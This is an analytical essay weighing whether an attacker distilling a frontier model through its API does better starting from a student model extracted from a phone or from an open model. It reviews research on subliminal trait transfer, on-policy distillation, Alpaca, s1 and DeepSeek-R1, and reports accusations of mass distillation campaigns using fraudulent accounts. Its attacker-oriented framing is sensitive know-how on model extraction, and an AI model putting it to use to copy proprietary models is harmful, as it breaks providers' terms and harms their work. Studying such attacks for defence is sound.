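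A student small enough for a phone almost always differs in size from the model that taught it. The theorem therefore says nothing about AFM 3 Core and Gemini. The student resembles its teacher in what it writes, and the theorem needs resemblance in the weights. (Apple's 2025 model is a partial exception, since Apple built the teacher by expanding the student, but outsiders can't query that teacher.)

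Even with shared weights, the guarantee covers only the first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local result that need not hold once the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) also notes that the theory guarantees nothing about the later steps of a real training run. A frontier teacher has been through months of training, which is far more than one small step.

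Experiments at first seemed to confirm that the student must start from the same weights as the teacher. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models. In August 2026, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* proposed that this is because the teacher behaves much like a random network for this purpose, and only a student with the same initial weights can recover the trait from the teacher's numbers.

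Two months later, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between models that shared neither initial weights nor training data. They worked mainly with Pythia and OLMo, two series of open research models. In the text-only version, the student trained on numbers from a teacher with a favourite animal. They counted a run as a success if the student then gave that animal a higher probability than any control student trained on neutral numbers did.

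| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in probability, successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Shared weights made a very large difference with text alone, but they are not necessary. The advantage disappeared under on-policy distillation, which used ordinary text instead of numbers. A preference for bears transferred between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, which included different sizes of Pythia and different generations of Qwen. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the teacher from a different model passed on more of the preference than a teacher built from the student's own base model, though five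 of those 13 teachers had a weaker preference to begin with.

On-policy transfer may also have a fairly ordinary explanation. When Tang and colleagues excluded animal-name tokens from the loss, almost none of the preference passed from a 160-million-parameter Pythia to a 410-million-parameter one. That student had apparently been learning the preference from the probabilities of the animal names themselves, as in any distillation. Some transfer remained when teacher and student were the same model.

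An attacker who gets only text is in the setting where a common origin mattered most, which supports the head-start view. But the pairs with strong transfer in that setting had identical starting weights, and no phone model shares its starting weights with Gemini. The transferred trait was also a preference for certain animals, which is weak evidence about mathematics or programming. The smallest Pythia model's preference transferred to models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, but little transferred from any of them to it, and an attacker needs transfer from large models to small ones.

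The effect also depends on training details. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters showed transfer when training updated a small adapter, but not when it updated all their weights. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they updated all the weights of the 160-million-parameter Pythia. An attacker would be unwise to rely on such a sensitive effect.

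### A student that learns better from its own family

The most relevant evidence concerns mathematical reasoning. In *CompassOPD*, Gu, Si and colleagues (2026) used on-policy distillation to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The student kept improving with a larger Qwen3 model as its teacher. With a teacher from the newer Qwen3.5 series, it levelled off after limited early gains, even though Gu and colleagues had first fine-tuned it on text generated by that teacher to reduce differences in style. They had also aligned the two models' vocabularies so that their probabilities were comparable.

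A stronger outside teacher did not help the student. Gu and colleagues compared two Qwen3.5 teachers whose average scores were 16.7 points apart, and their students' scores were only 0.1 points apart.

To see why, they scored the same student-written text with three Qwen3.5 models. For each stretch of text, on-policy distillation raises the student's probability if the teacher gives the text a higher probability than the student does, and lowers it otherwise. Qwen3.5-0.8B, which was worse at reasoning than the student, would have moved the probability in the same direction as the strongest teacher 70% of the time. Most of what the student learned was how Qwen3.5 models write, which a weak model from the same family could have taught it.

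Write $p$ for the strong teacher's probability, $r$ for that of its weak relative and $q_\theta$ for the student's. The training signal splits exactly into two parts:

$$\log p - \log q_\theta = \underbrace{(\log r - \log q_\theta)}_{\text{family offset}} + \underbrace{(\log p - \log r)}_{\text{capability shift}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the student gives a token a probability of 0.4, the weak relative gives it 0.1 and the strong teacher gives it 0.2. The capability shift is $\log 2 \approx +0.69$, because the token became more likely as the family got better at reasoning. But the family offset is $\log 0.25 \approx -1.39$, because Qwen3.5 models in general use the token less than the student does. The sum is $-0.69$, so ordinary distillation makes the student less likely to use the token, even though the gain in reasoning made it more likely in the teacher's family.

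This explains how closeness could help, and it may also explain why overlap mattered in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation*. A student with the teacher's habits has a small offset, so more of each correction concerns ability. Gu and colleagues' results on three students of the same Qwen3.5 teacher are consistent with this. Plain on-policy distillation added 6.2 points to Qwen3-4B, which has the same developer as the teacher, compared with 2.6 for OLMo-3-7B and 1.0 for IBM's Granite4.1-3B. The comparison is rough because the students began with different abilities and Qwen3-4B was trained on a different set of problems.

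Other results in the paper fit less well. Granite is from a different family than Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, yet it gained about four points from the Qwen3 teacher and only one from the Qwen3.5 teacher. Some teachers may simply be easier to learn from. A gain of 6.2 points from a teacher in another family is also a real improvement, even if it came early and then stopped.

### The extracted model as a yardstick

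Gu and colleagues' remedy was to remove the offset. Their method, CompassOPD, scores the student's text with both the strong teacher and the weak relative and trains only on the difference between them. It also holds the student near its initial behaviour $q_0$, with a strength $\alpha$. The ideal result is

$$q^*(v) \propto q_0(v)\left(\frac{p(v)}{r(v)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value they used, the ratio is squared. In the example, the strong teacher gives the token twice the probability that its weaker relative does, so the token would get four times its original weight before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The student keeps its existing behaviour and learns only what changed between the weak model and the strong one.

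In the main comparison, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B taught all three students, and Qwen3.5-0.8B served as its weak relative. The average scores on seven sets of mathematics problems were:

| Student | Fine-tuned on the teacher's text | Plain on-policy distillation | CompassOPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite4.1-3B | 24.39 | 25.36 | 30.86 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.79 | 34.94 | 37.08 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.36 | 32.93 | 34.74 |

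The gain over plain distillation was 5.50 points for Granite, 2.14 for Qwen3-4B and 1.81 for OLMo. When Gu and colleagues put the offset back in stages, Granite's score fell at every stage.

These results suggest a use for the extracted model that neither side of the debate has in mind. An attacker could start from the best open model available and keep the copied student frozen as a reference for distinguishing the teacher's ability from its manner. Gu and colleagues worry that the largest models may have no small, related public model to use as this reference. As a substitute, they ran the teacher with most of its experts switched off, which kept 3.43 points of Granite's gain. An API customer can't do this because it requires the teacher's weights, but might be able to use a student copied off a phone instead.

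Some of the copy's defects would matter less in this role. The attacker only has to run the copy, not train it further, so heavy compression is less of an obstacle, although it might distort the probabilities. Weakness at mathematics isn't a problem either, since the method calls for a related model much weaker than the teacher. With the 0.8B model as the yardstick, Granite's score rose from 26.50 with a 2B teacher to 30.86 with the 35B one. Core Advanced, which did badly on mathematics in Simon's tests, might therefore work better as a yardstick than as a starting model.

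The method needs the teacher's log-probabilities for text that another model wrote, which an API may not supply. It also needs a reference model closely related to the teacher. Every reference model that Gu and colleagues tested was either a smaller model from the teacher's release series or the teacher with fewer experts running. As far as anyone knows, Apple pretrained AFM 3 separately and used Gemini's outputs to refine it. If AFM 3 shares only some of Gemini's habits, subtracting its scores would leave part of the offset and could add some of Apple's habits to the signal. Gemma is a free alternative for Gemini, and as the base of Nano 4 it is already the closest public relative of one shipped student. The extracted copy would be worth the trouble only if it matched Gemini's style more closely than Gemma does.

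### Old relatives and damaged ones

A developer's models may not stay closely related for long. Gu and colleagues define a family as a release series, which usually has its own vocabulary and training recipe, and they count Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 as different families even though one company made both. By that definition, a student that a developer shipped last year could belong to a different family from the model behind its API this year.

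AFM 3 may already be in this position. Core Advanced uses the vocabulary of Gemini 2.0, and Google has since released at least one newer generation of Gemini. An attacker could query an older Gemini for as long as Google sells it, but it would be a weaker teacher. A student from an older generation of the teacher's family may still be better than an unrelated one, since Qwen3-4B gained more from the Qwen3.5 teacher than either of the students from other companies did.

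Closeness to the teacher is also of little use if the student isn't very capable. In *KDFP*, Swift and Psounis (2026) compared two small students for Pythia 2.8B. One was the teacher cut down to fewer layers, which made it maximally compatible with the original. The other was Pythia 1.4B, a smaller model pretrained separately. They distilled the teacher into each student over 100 million tokens, with full access to the teacher's internals, and tested both students on HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the most plausible of four endings to a passage.

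The cut-down student scored 25.9% after distillation, barely better than guessing. Ordinary fine-tuning without the teacher brought it to 30.2%. The pretrained students scored between 41% and 42%. Earlier researchers had made cut-down students work by pretraining them again, which neither Swift and Psounis nor most attackers could afford.

The contrast is weaker evidence against the head-start view than it looks. Removing layers breaks a model, whereas a shipped student works well enough for millions of people to use it. Pythia 1.4B also comes from the same series as the teacher and was trained on the same data, so the experiment never compared a related model with an unrelated one. And distillation hardly changed the pretrained students' score, which was 41.6% before it began, so their lead came entirely from pretraining.

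Swift and Psounis also found weak evidence that closeness between teacher and student helps. Their best student averaged 43.6% over nine benchmarks. The average fell to 43.2% when they first fine-tuned the teacher on the training data, and to 43.0% when they used a teacher more than twice as large. They suspect both changes moved the teacher's internal representations further from the student's. But the differences are about half a point, far less than the gap between students with and without sound pretraining.

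## The view that open models are an equal or better start

An extracted student's head start may be mostly its teacher's style, and another model can learn much of that from a modest number of answers. Problem-solving ability comes mainly from pretraining, and an attacker can download a well-pretrained open model for free. Open models also come in many sizes and at full precision, so an attacker can train several on a small sample of the teacher's answers and keep the one that learns best. The extracted student is a single model built to fit on a phone, and it would have to outperform that open model to be the better starting point.

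The best-known public successes in API distillation all started from open models, and their results depended more on the quality of the starting model than on how closely it was related to the teacher.

### Copying ChatGPT in 2023

In *Alpaca*, an early example from Stanford University, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's first-generation LLaMA 7B on 52,000 instructions and answers from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI then sold through its API. They started with 175 examples written by people and prompted the OpenAI model to produce more in the same style. Generating the data cost less than $500, and three hours of training on eight GPUs cost less than $100.

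That comes to just under one cent per example, close to the hypothetical price used earlier. At this scale, an extracted student could save little money. Even with a query ratio of 0.75, it would have cut Alpaca's data bill by about $125.

The five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. Taori and colleagues acknowledged the test's limited scale and diversity, since it covered everyday requests such as writing emails and social media posts. They also noticed that Alpaca often made things up, even compared with its teacher. For instance, it wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

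Two months later, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether such copies had gained ability or only style. They fine-tuned GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion, on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Most of the data was ChatGPT output that users had already posted online. About 70 crowd workers judged the results on 255 prompts and rated around 70% of the copies' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

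The copies did much worse on tests with checkable answers. In general knowledge, programming and factual recall, this broad training left them no better than the models they had started from, and sometimes worse, even when Gudibande and colleagues added more data. The copies had mainly learned to sound like ChatGPT:

| Measure | LLaMA before training | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | A second ChatGPT answer |
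|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The last column compares two of ChatGPT's own answers to the same prompt, which is roughly the best score a copy could get. Training on 20 million tokens closed about 70% of the gap to that score in word overlap and all of it in tone. At 1,000 tokens per answer, that is 20,000 answers, which would cost $200 at one cent each. If starting from a shipped student saves only a few hundred dollars, getting its weights off a phone is hardly worth the work.

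These are coarse measures of style, though. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, differences in habit still caused problems after the student had trained on its teacher's text. An extracted student might have an advantage in habits that are harder to learn than tone of voice.

Larger starting models, in contrast, did steadily better on the same tests. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open-source developers would gain most by building better base models. But they used size as a stand-in for quality, so they did not show how differences in pretraining affect models of the same size.

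Narrow imitation worked much better than broad imitation. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers about facts found in Wikipedia, and trained LLaMA on those alone. On Natural Questions, a test of such facts, the 7B model rose from 17 to 22 and the 13B model from 20 to 27, while ChatGPT scored 31. Training on broad data had lowered the same two models to 10 and 15. On this test, ChatGPT's answers raised scores more than a better starting model did, since moving from 7B to 13B without imitation training added only three points. The same would likely hold for an attacker who wants a single skill.

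### A thousand worked solutions

By early 2025, imitation was producing large gains in reasoning as well as style. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) brought an open model close to its teacher on competition mathematics with only 1,000 training examples. They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. The teacher was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, whose API returned the model's reasoning along with its answer.

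Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly competition mathematics but also science olympiads, law and logic exams, and qualifying exams for doctoral students in statistics. Gemini wrote its reasoning and a solution for each. They then discarded failed and badly formatted examples, which left 51,581, and took 384 directly from sources they trusted.

To find difficult questions, they dropped any that either of two Qwen2.5 models could solve, which left 24,496. They filled the remaining places by repeatedly choosing a subject at random and drawing one question from it, favouring those on which Gemini had reasoned at length. The final set covered 50 subjects.

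Fine-tuning on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. Muennighoff and colleagues also used a technique they call budget forcing when running the finished model, s1-32B. The technique cuts the reasoning off at a limit or, if the model would stop too early, adds "Wait" to make it continue.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before training | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
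| After training on 1,000 examples | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| With budget forcing as well | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 60.0% | not tested | not tested |

MATH500 is a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of doctoral-level science questions. The comparison with the teacher uses only AIME, where s1-32B solved 17 of the 30 problems and Gemini solved 18.

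The choice of examples seems to have mattered a lot. Training on 1,000 randomly picked questions gave an AIME score of 36.7%, and training on questions spread evenly over subjects, regardless of difficulty, gave 26.7%, the same as before training. Choosing the questions with the longest reasoning also gave worse results than the full selection procedure. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 processor-hours instead of 7 and gave 53.3%, which is one more problem solved than with the selected 1,000 under the same settings. The test's 30 problems are too few to settle such a small difference, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 points worse than the selected set to 20 points better.

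An attacker repeating this work from scratch would need far more than 1,000 queries. The selection depended on the length of Gemini's reasoning, so Muennighoff and colleagues had to query Gemini about all 59,029 questions first. That is slightly more than the number of examples used to train Alpaca. An attacker would need only 1,000 queries if they reused the published list of selected questions.

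### Why imitation worked better this time

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already seen large amounts of reasoning during pretraining, and that fine-tuning only activated an ability it had. The model already solved 84% of MATH500 before it was fine-tuned on Gemini's outputs. Gudibande and colleagues had earlier explained their own failures in a similar way, describing fine-tuning as a way to help a model extract what it already knows, which implies that it does little for a model that knows little.

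*s1* does not test this explanation because all its training runs used the same starting model. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states more firmly that the result reveals reasoning ability "latent in pretrained weights", but it relies on the same experiment.

The training material had also changed. A ChatGPT conversation mostly contains finished answers, while Gemini's text showed each step, including failed attempts, so the student could learn a procedure. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) reports that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned more from teachers that reasoned explicitly than from larger or more accurate teachers that did not. Correct answers were evidently not essential, since an automated grader accepted only 53.6% of the solutions in the s1 training set.

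Muennighoff and colleagues also had a narrower aim: they wanted to improve mathematics and science performance rather than copy Gemini completely, and narrow imitation had already worked in 2023. Nobody has separated the effects of the better starting model, the visible reasoning and the narrower aim. If the starting model was decisive, an attacker should look for the one with the most latent ability, which is unlikely to be a model that had to fit on a phone.

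The student, made by Alibaba, needed no prior connection to its teacher, made by Google. Muennighoff and colleagues later got a better model, s1.1, by replacing Gemini's reasoning with that of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes s1.1 as a family that covers several sizes of Qwen. Some teachers work less well with this method. When Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, had Claude 3.7 write new reasoning for the s1 questions, students trained on it did worse than students of R1.

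### The same answers in Qwen and Llama

DeepSeek ran the closest thing to a controlled test of starting models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its technical report on the R1 model, describes fine-tuning six open models, four Qwen and two Llama, on the same set of about 800,000 examples generated with R1. DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on the six models, so the differences in the results come from the starting models and how each responded to training.

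| Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% | 954 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 1189 |
| Llama 8B | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% | 1205 |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% | 1481 |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% | 1691 |
| Llama 70B | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% | 1633 |

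The 7B Qwen and the 8B Llama performed similarly. Qwen led by about five points on AIME and four on MATH-500, they tied on science, and Llama was slightly ahead on the two programming tests. Guha and colleagues list Qwen's starting model as Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, and this explains its lead in that subject. Size made a much bigger difference, as going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters nearly doubled the AIME score.

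Neither company's models were related to R1, so these results can't show how much a student gains from being related to its teacher. They do show that ordinary open models can learn a great deal from an unrelated teacher when given plenty of data, and an extracted student of similar size would have to beat their scores. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of R1's answers, and it reached only 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version.

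A shared design may be part of the reason. In their survey of extraction attacks, Zhao and colleagues argue that distillation becomes practical as commercial models' architectures become more alike. They infer this from earlier attacks and don't compare starting models, but it fits DeepSeek's results, because Qwen and Llama are transformers, like nearly all large language models.

Guha and colleagues repeated the comparison with another teacher and reported the scores before training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, a public dataset whose solutions come from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model in the Qwen family.

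| Test | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after | Qwen's lead, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0 → 54.3 | 4.7 → 37.0 | 10.3 → 17.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.0 → 41.0 | 0.3 → 30.3 | 7.7 → 10.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 53.5 → 86.8 | 15.8 → 75.2 | 37.7 → 11.6 |
| MATH500 | 70.6 → 89.0 | 43.2 → 83.8 | 27.4 → 5.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 23.7 → 51.0 | 25.8 → 45.1 | −2.1 → 5.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 33.0 → 43.7 | 13.1 → 44.4 | 19.9 → −0.7 |

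A lead before training was a poor guide to the lead afterwards. Qwen began 20 points ahead on LiveCodeBench and finished slightly behind. Its large leads on the two easier mathematics tests, AMC and MATH500, mostly disappeared. But its lead grew on AIME, the hardest of the mathematics tests, and on GPQA it overtook a model that had started slightly ahead. So an extracted student that beats every open model of its size when it is extracted may not stay ahead after 100,000 queries, and one that starts level could finish ahead.

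Supporters of the head-start view could instead attribute Qwen's growing lead on AIME to its learning from a related model. With R1 as the teacher, the lead over Llama was only five points. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether this explanation is right, including the amount of data and the version of Qwen.

Guha and colleagues also found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct than R1, by about two points on average across their tests, although R1 is the stronger model. This might also be because QwQ and the student are both Qwen models, or QwQ's reasoning may be easier for a small model to learn from. Testing these explanations would require more teachers and a student from outside the Qwen family.

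### Eleven teachers and five starting models

Yang, Lai and colleagues ran such a test in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (January 2026). They had 11 reasoning models solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems, then trained five open base models on each teacher's solutions. They repeated the procedure three times and averaged the results. The table gives average scores on four mathematics tests for six of the teachers.

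| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 47.3 | 29.6 | 28.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 33.0 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 61.9 | 51.8 | 33.3 | 28.2 |
| Nemotron-Super | 82.3 | 72.2 | 56.4 | 48.3 | 33.0 | 23.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 47.9 | 40.7 | 22.9 | 15.2 |
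| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7 | 54.1 | 40.2 | 35.2 | 18.2 | 14.5 |

The five students finished in the same order under all 11 teachers. Changing the teacher moved a given student's score by 14 to 23 points, while changing the student moved the score by 40 to 52. Size alone does not explain the order, since Qwen3-4B beat the older and larger Qwen2.5-7B every time and beat the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-3B by at least 21 points. Choosing a recent open model therefore matters a great deal, and an attacker can switch to a better one whenever one comes out.

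The grid also allows a rough test of whether students learn better from teachers in their own model family. If they do, Qwen2.5-7B should outscore Llama-3.1-8B by more when the teacher is also a Qwen model. Its lead averaged 24.1 points with the five Qwen teachers and 23.3 with the other six, so sharing a family seems to have added less than a point. Llama gained no obvious benefit from Nemotron-Super, which Nvidia built on a Llama model. Its score of 23.7 with that teacher was only its sixth best, and it scored higher with four of the five Qwen teachers.

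Having a teacher and student from the same release series may have mattered slightly more. Qwen3-4B led Qwen2.5-7B by an average of 9.1 points with Qwen3 teachers and 6.5 points with teachers from other companies. But the lead was just as large with QwQ-32B, which predates Qwen3, as with the Qwen3 teachers, so the newer student may just be better at using good reasoning from any source.

Some comparisons in the grid favour the head-start view. Qwen2.5-7B did 4.7 points better with QwQ-32B than with R1, while Llama did one point worse with QwQ-32B. This would be expected if students learn better from teachers in their own family, and it agrees with the result from Guha and colleagues. The two GPT-OSS teachers, both from OpenAI, also produced weak students in every column, though the teachers themselves scored well. Yang and colleagues suspect that reasoning from a distant family is harder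 to learn from. None of the five students was closely related to GPT-OSS, so the grid doesn't show how much better a closely related student would have done. A student distilled by OpenAI might have gained far more from the GPT-OSS solutions.

### How much familiarity helps

Yang and colleagues tried to measure whether a particular teacher's text suits a particular student. Surprise alone was a poor measure. For Qwen2.5-7B, text from Magistral-Small was the least surprising, averaging 0.55 per token, and training on it gave a score of 47.6. Text from Qwen3-8B averaged 0.65 and gave a higher score of 52.0, while text from the smaller GPT-OSS model averaged 1.36 and gave 42.7.

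Their own measure, the rank-surprisal ratio, takes into account where each token comes in the student's list of candidates, with the most probable token ranked first:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_t \operatorname{rank}_\theta(y_t)}{\sum_t -\log q_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

A lower ratio is better. The ratio is low when the student gives the teacher's tokens low probabilities but still ranks them near the top. Suppose a student gives a token a probability of 0.1. The surprise is about 2.3 whatever the token's rank, so the ratio is 0.9 if the token is the student's second choice and 2.2 if it is the fifth. In the first case, the student already nearly does what the teacher does. Over whole sets of solutions, the ratio for Qwen2.5-7B was 2.89 with text from Qwen3-8B and 3.83 with text from GPT-OSS-20B. Across the five students, the ratio's correlation with the scores after training averaged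 0.86.

This makes the head-start view more precise. Distillation should have moved many of the teacher's preferred tokens up the extracted student's ranking, which lowers the ratio's numerator, and made those tokens less surprising, which lowers its denominator. The ratio could therefore rise or fall. An extracted student would benefit most from a teacher whose text is as hard for open models to predict as GPT-OSS's, and might gain nothing from one whose text they already predict well.

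An attacker with both starting models could compute the ratio for each on a few hundred of the teacher's answers before paying for more. The result would be only a hint about which model to start from, because Yang and colleagues used the ratio to choose teachers and solutions for one student, not to compare students, and a model well matched to the teacher can still be a weak learner.

### What an extracted student could still add

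No experiment in this line of work included a shipped student. The results show that an attacker can do well with an open model, but not that an extracted one would add nothing. In the grid, models counted as related only because the same company made both. A student trained on its teacher's answers, as AFM 3 very probably was, may be more closely related to its teacher than Qwen2.5-7B is to QwQ-32B. The benefit of less than a point could therefore underestimate what an extracted student would gain.

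The emphasis on pretraining could favour the extracted model. If the best-pretrained model makes the best start, and Apple's or Google's phone model is better pretrained than any open model of its size, the attacker should prefer the phone model regardless of its teacher. Core Advanced is weak at mathematics, so it is unlikely to be the better start for that subject, though less is known about AFM 3 Core. The extracted student might also do better on writing or dictation, which few of these studies measured.

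Familiarity with the teacher is most likely to determine which starting model does best when the candidates are otherwise similar. After training on R1's answers, the 7B Qwen and the 8B Llama were within about five points of each other on every percentage score, so even a small benefit from having already learned from the teacher could have put a third model ahead of both. A benefit that small would have made little difference between Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, which were 25 to 35 points apart in the grid.

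In the OpenThoughts project, Guha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary open model, on 1.2 million examples from QwQ-32B. It averaged 55.3 on 12 tests, while DeepSeek's own 7B student of R1, a stronger teacher than QwQ-32B, averaged 42.9. This appears to support starting from an open model, but Guha and colleagues credit much of the lead to their dataset, and the comparison doesn't show how much DeepSeek's student would have improved with the same examples.

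The distinction between the two kinds of starting model is also blurry. *The distillation panic*, an Interconnects essay by one of the developers of the open Olmo models, calls training on other models' outputs standard practice. It describes Olmo as distilled from a mixture of open and closed models, and Nvidia's latest Nemotron models as largely distilled from Chinese open ones. Some open models may therefore have picked up habits from a frontier model before an attacker downloads them. s1-32B, whose weights are free to download, certainly has, because it learned from an earlier Gemini model.

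## What DeepSeek and the other accused laboratories started from

Alpaca and s1 were small experiments with published methods. If the accusers are right, the largest API distillation campaigns were run by Chinese companies that build their own large models and query American models for extra training data. American companies and agencies have accused at least eight of these companies since 2025. These cases are the best available indication of which starting model a well-funded attacker chooses, though the accusers have written much more about the queries than about the weights.

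### OpenAI's accusations against DeepSeek

OpenAI made its first accusation in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1. Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025) quotes a spokesperson who had seen some evidence of distillation by groups in China. Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025) adds that OpenAI considered this a breach of its terms of service. The company was still reviewing the evidence.

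In a February 2026 memo to the US House committee on China, described by Bloomberg in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories to train the next generation of R1. OpenAI's evidence came from activity on its own platform, where it had linked accounts to DeepSeek employees. It also believed that employees had written code to collect its models' outputs automatically. This is evidence that DeepSeek employees queried OpenAI's models, but it doesn't show how much any DeepSeek model learned from the answers.

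DeepSeek has denied part of this. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of their 2025 *Nature* paper that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek did not publish the training data, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Huan Sun of Ohio State University nevertheless called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure, but thought that other laboratories' replications showed DeepSeek's recipe could work without OpenAI's examples.

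DeepSeek's denial is narrower than the accusation. It covers only reasoning examples and the original R1, and it came five months before OpenAI's memo about R1's successor.

### The base model under R1

DeepSeek trained R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which it had pretrained itself on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). V3-Base has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Pretraining it cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American, and turning it into R1 cost another $294,000, about a twentieth as much.

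DeepSeek writes that it pretrained V3-Base only on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. But it found that some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. An attacker who never queried OpenAI could therefore still end up with a model trained on its outputs.

R1 got most of its reasoning from reinforcement learning, which depends heavily on the starting model. The model attempts a problem several times, software checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If no attempt succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce. For a model that solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

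$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With 16 attempts, a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 56% chance of producing at least one success to learn from, while one that succeeds 0.1% of the time has less than a 2% chance. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, a researcher named Kambhampati makes the same point, saying that V3-Base was already a good guesser and that training moved correct answers from somewhere in its top 15 or so guesses to first place.

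DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on two small models, a dense one with 7 billion parameters and a sparse one with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, a competition mathematics test, and both became repetitive as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only after moving to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. Of all these models, the 16-billion-parameter one is the closest in size to Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced, which has 20 billion parameters.

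Small size did not always prevent reinforcement learning from working. DeepSeek also applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B because Alibaba had released it in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, so it could not have learned its reasoning from o1's outputs. The experiment makes DeepSeek's denial more plausible because it shows that a model can develop such reasoning without imitating OpenAI's reasoning models, but it cannot show how DeepSeek trained R1.

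### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic published the most detailed figures in a February 2026 post, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence, and that the companies mainly targeted coding, tool use and the ability to carry out long tasks.

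AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba in a June letter seen by Reuters. The September edition of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by seven companies.

| Company | Exchanges, February post | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
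| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
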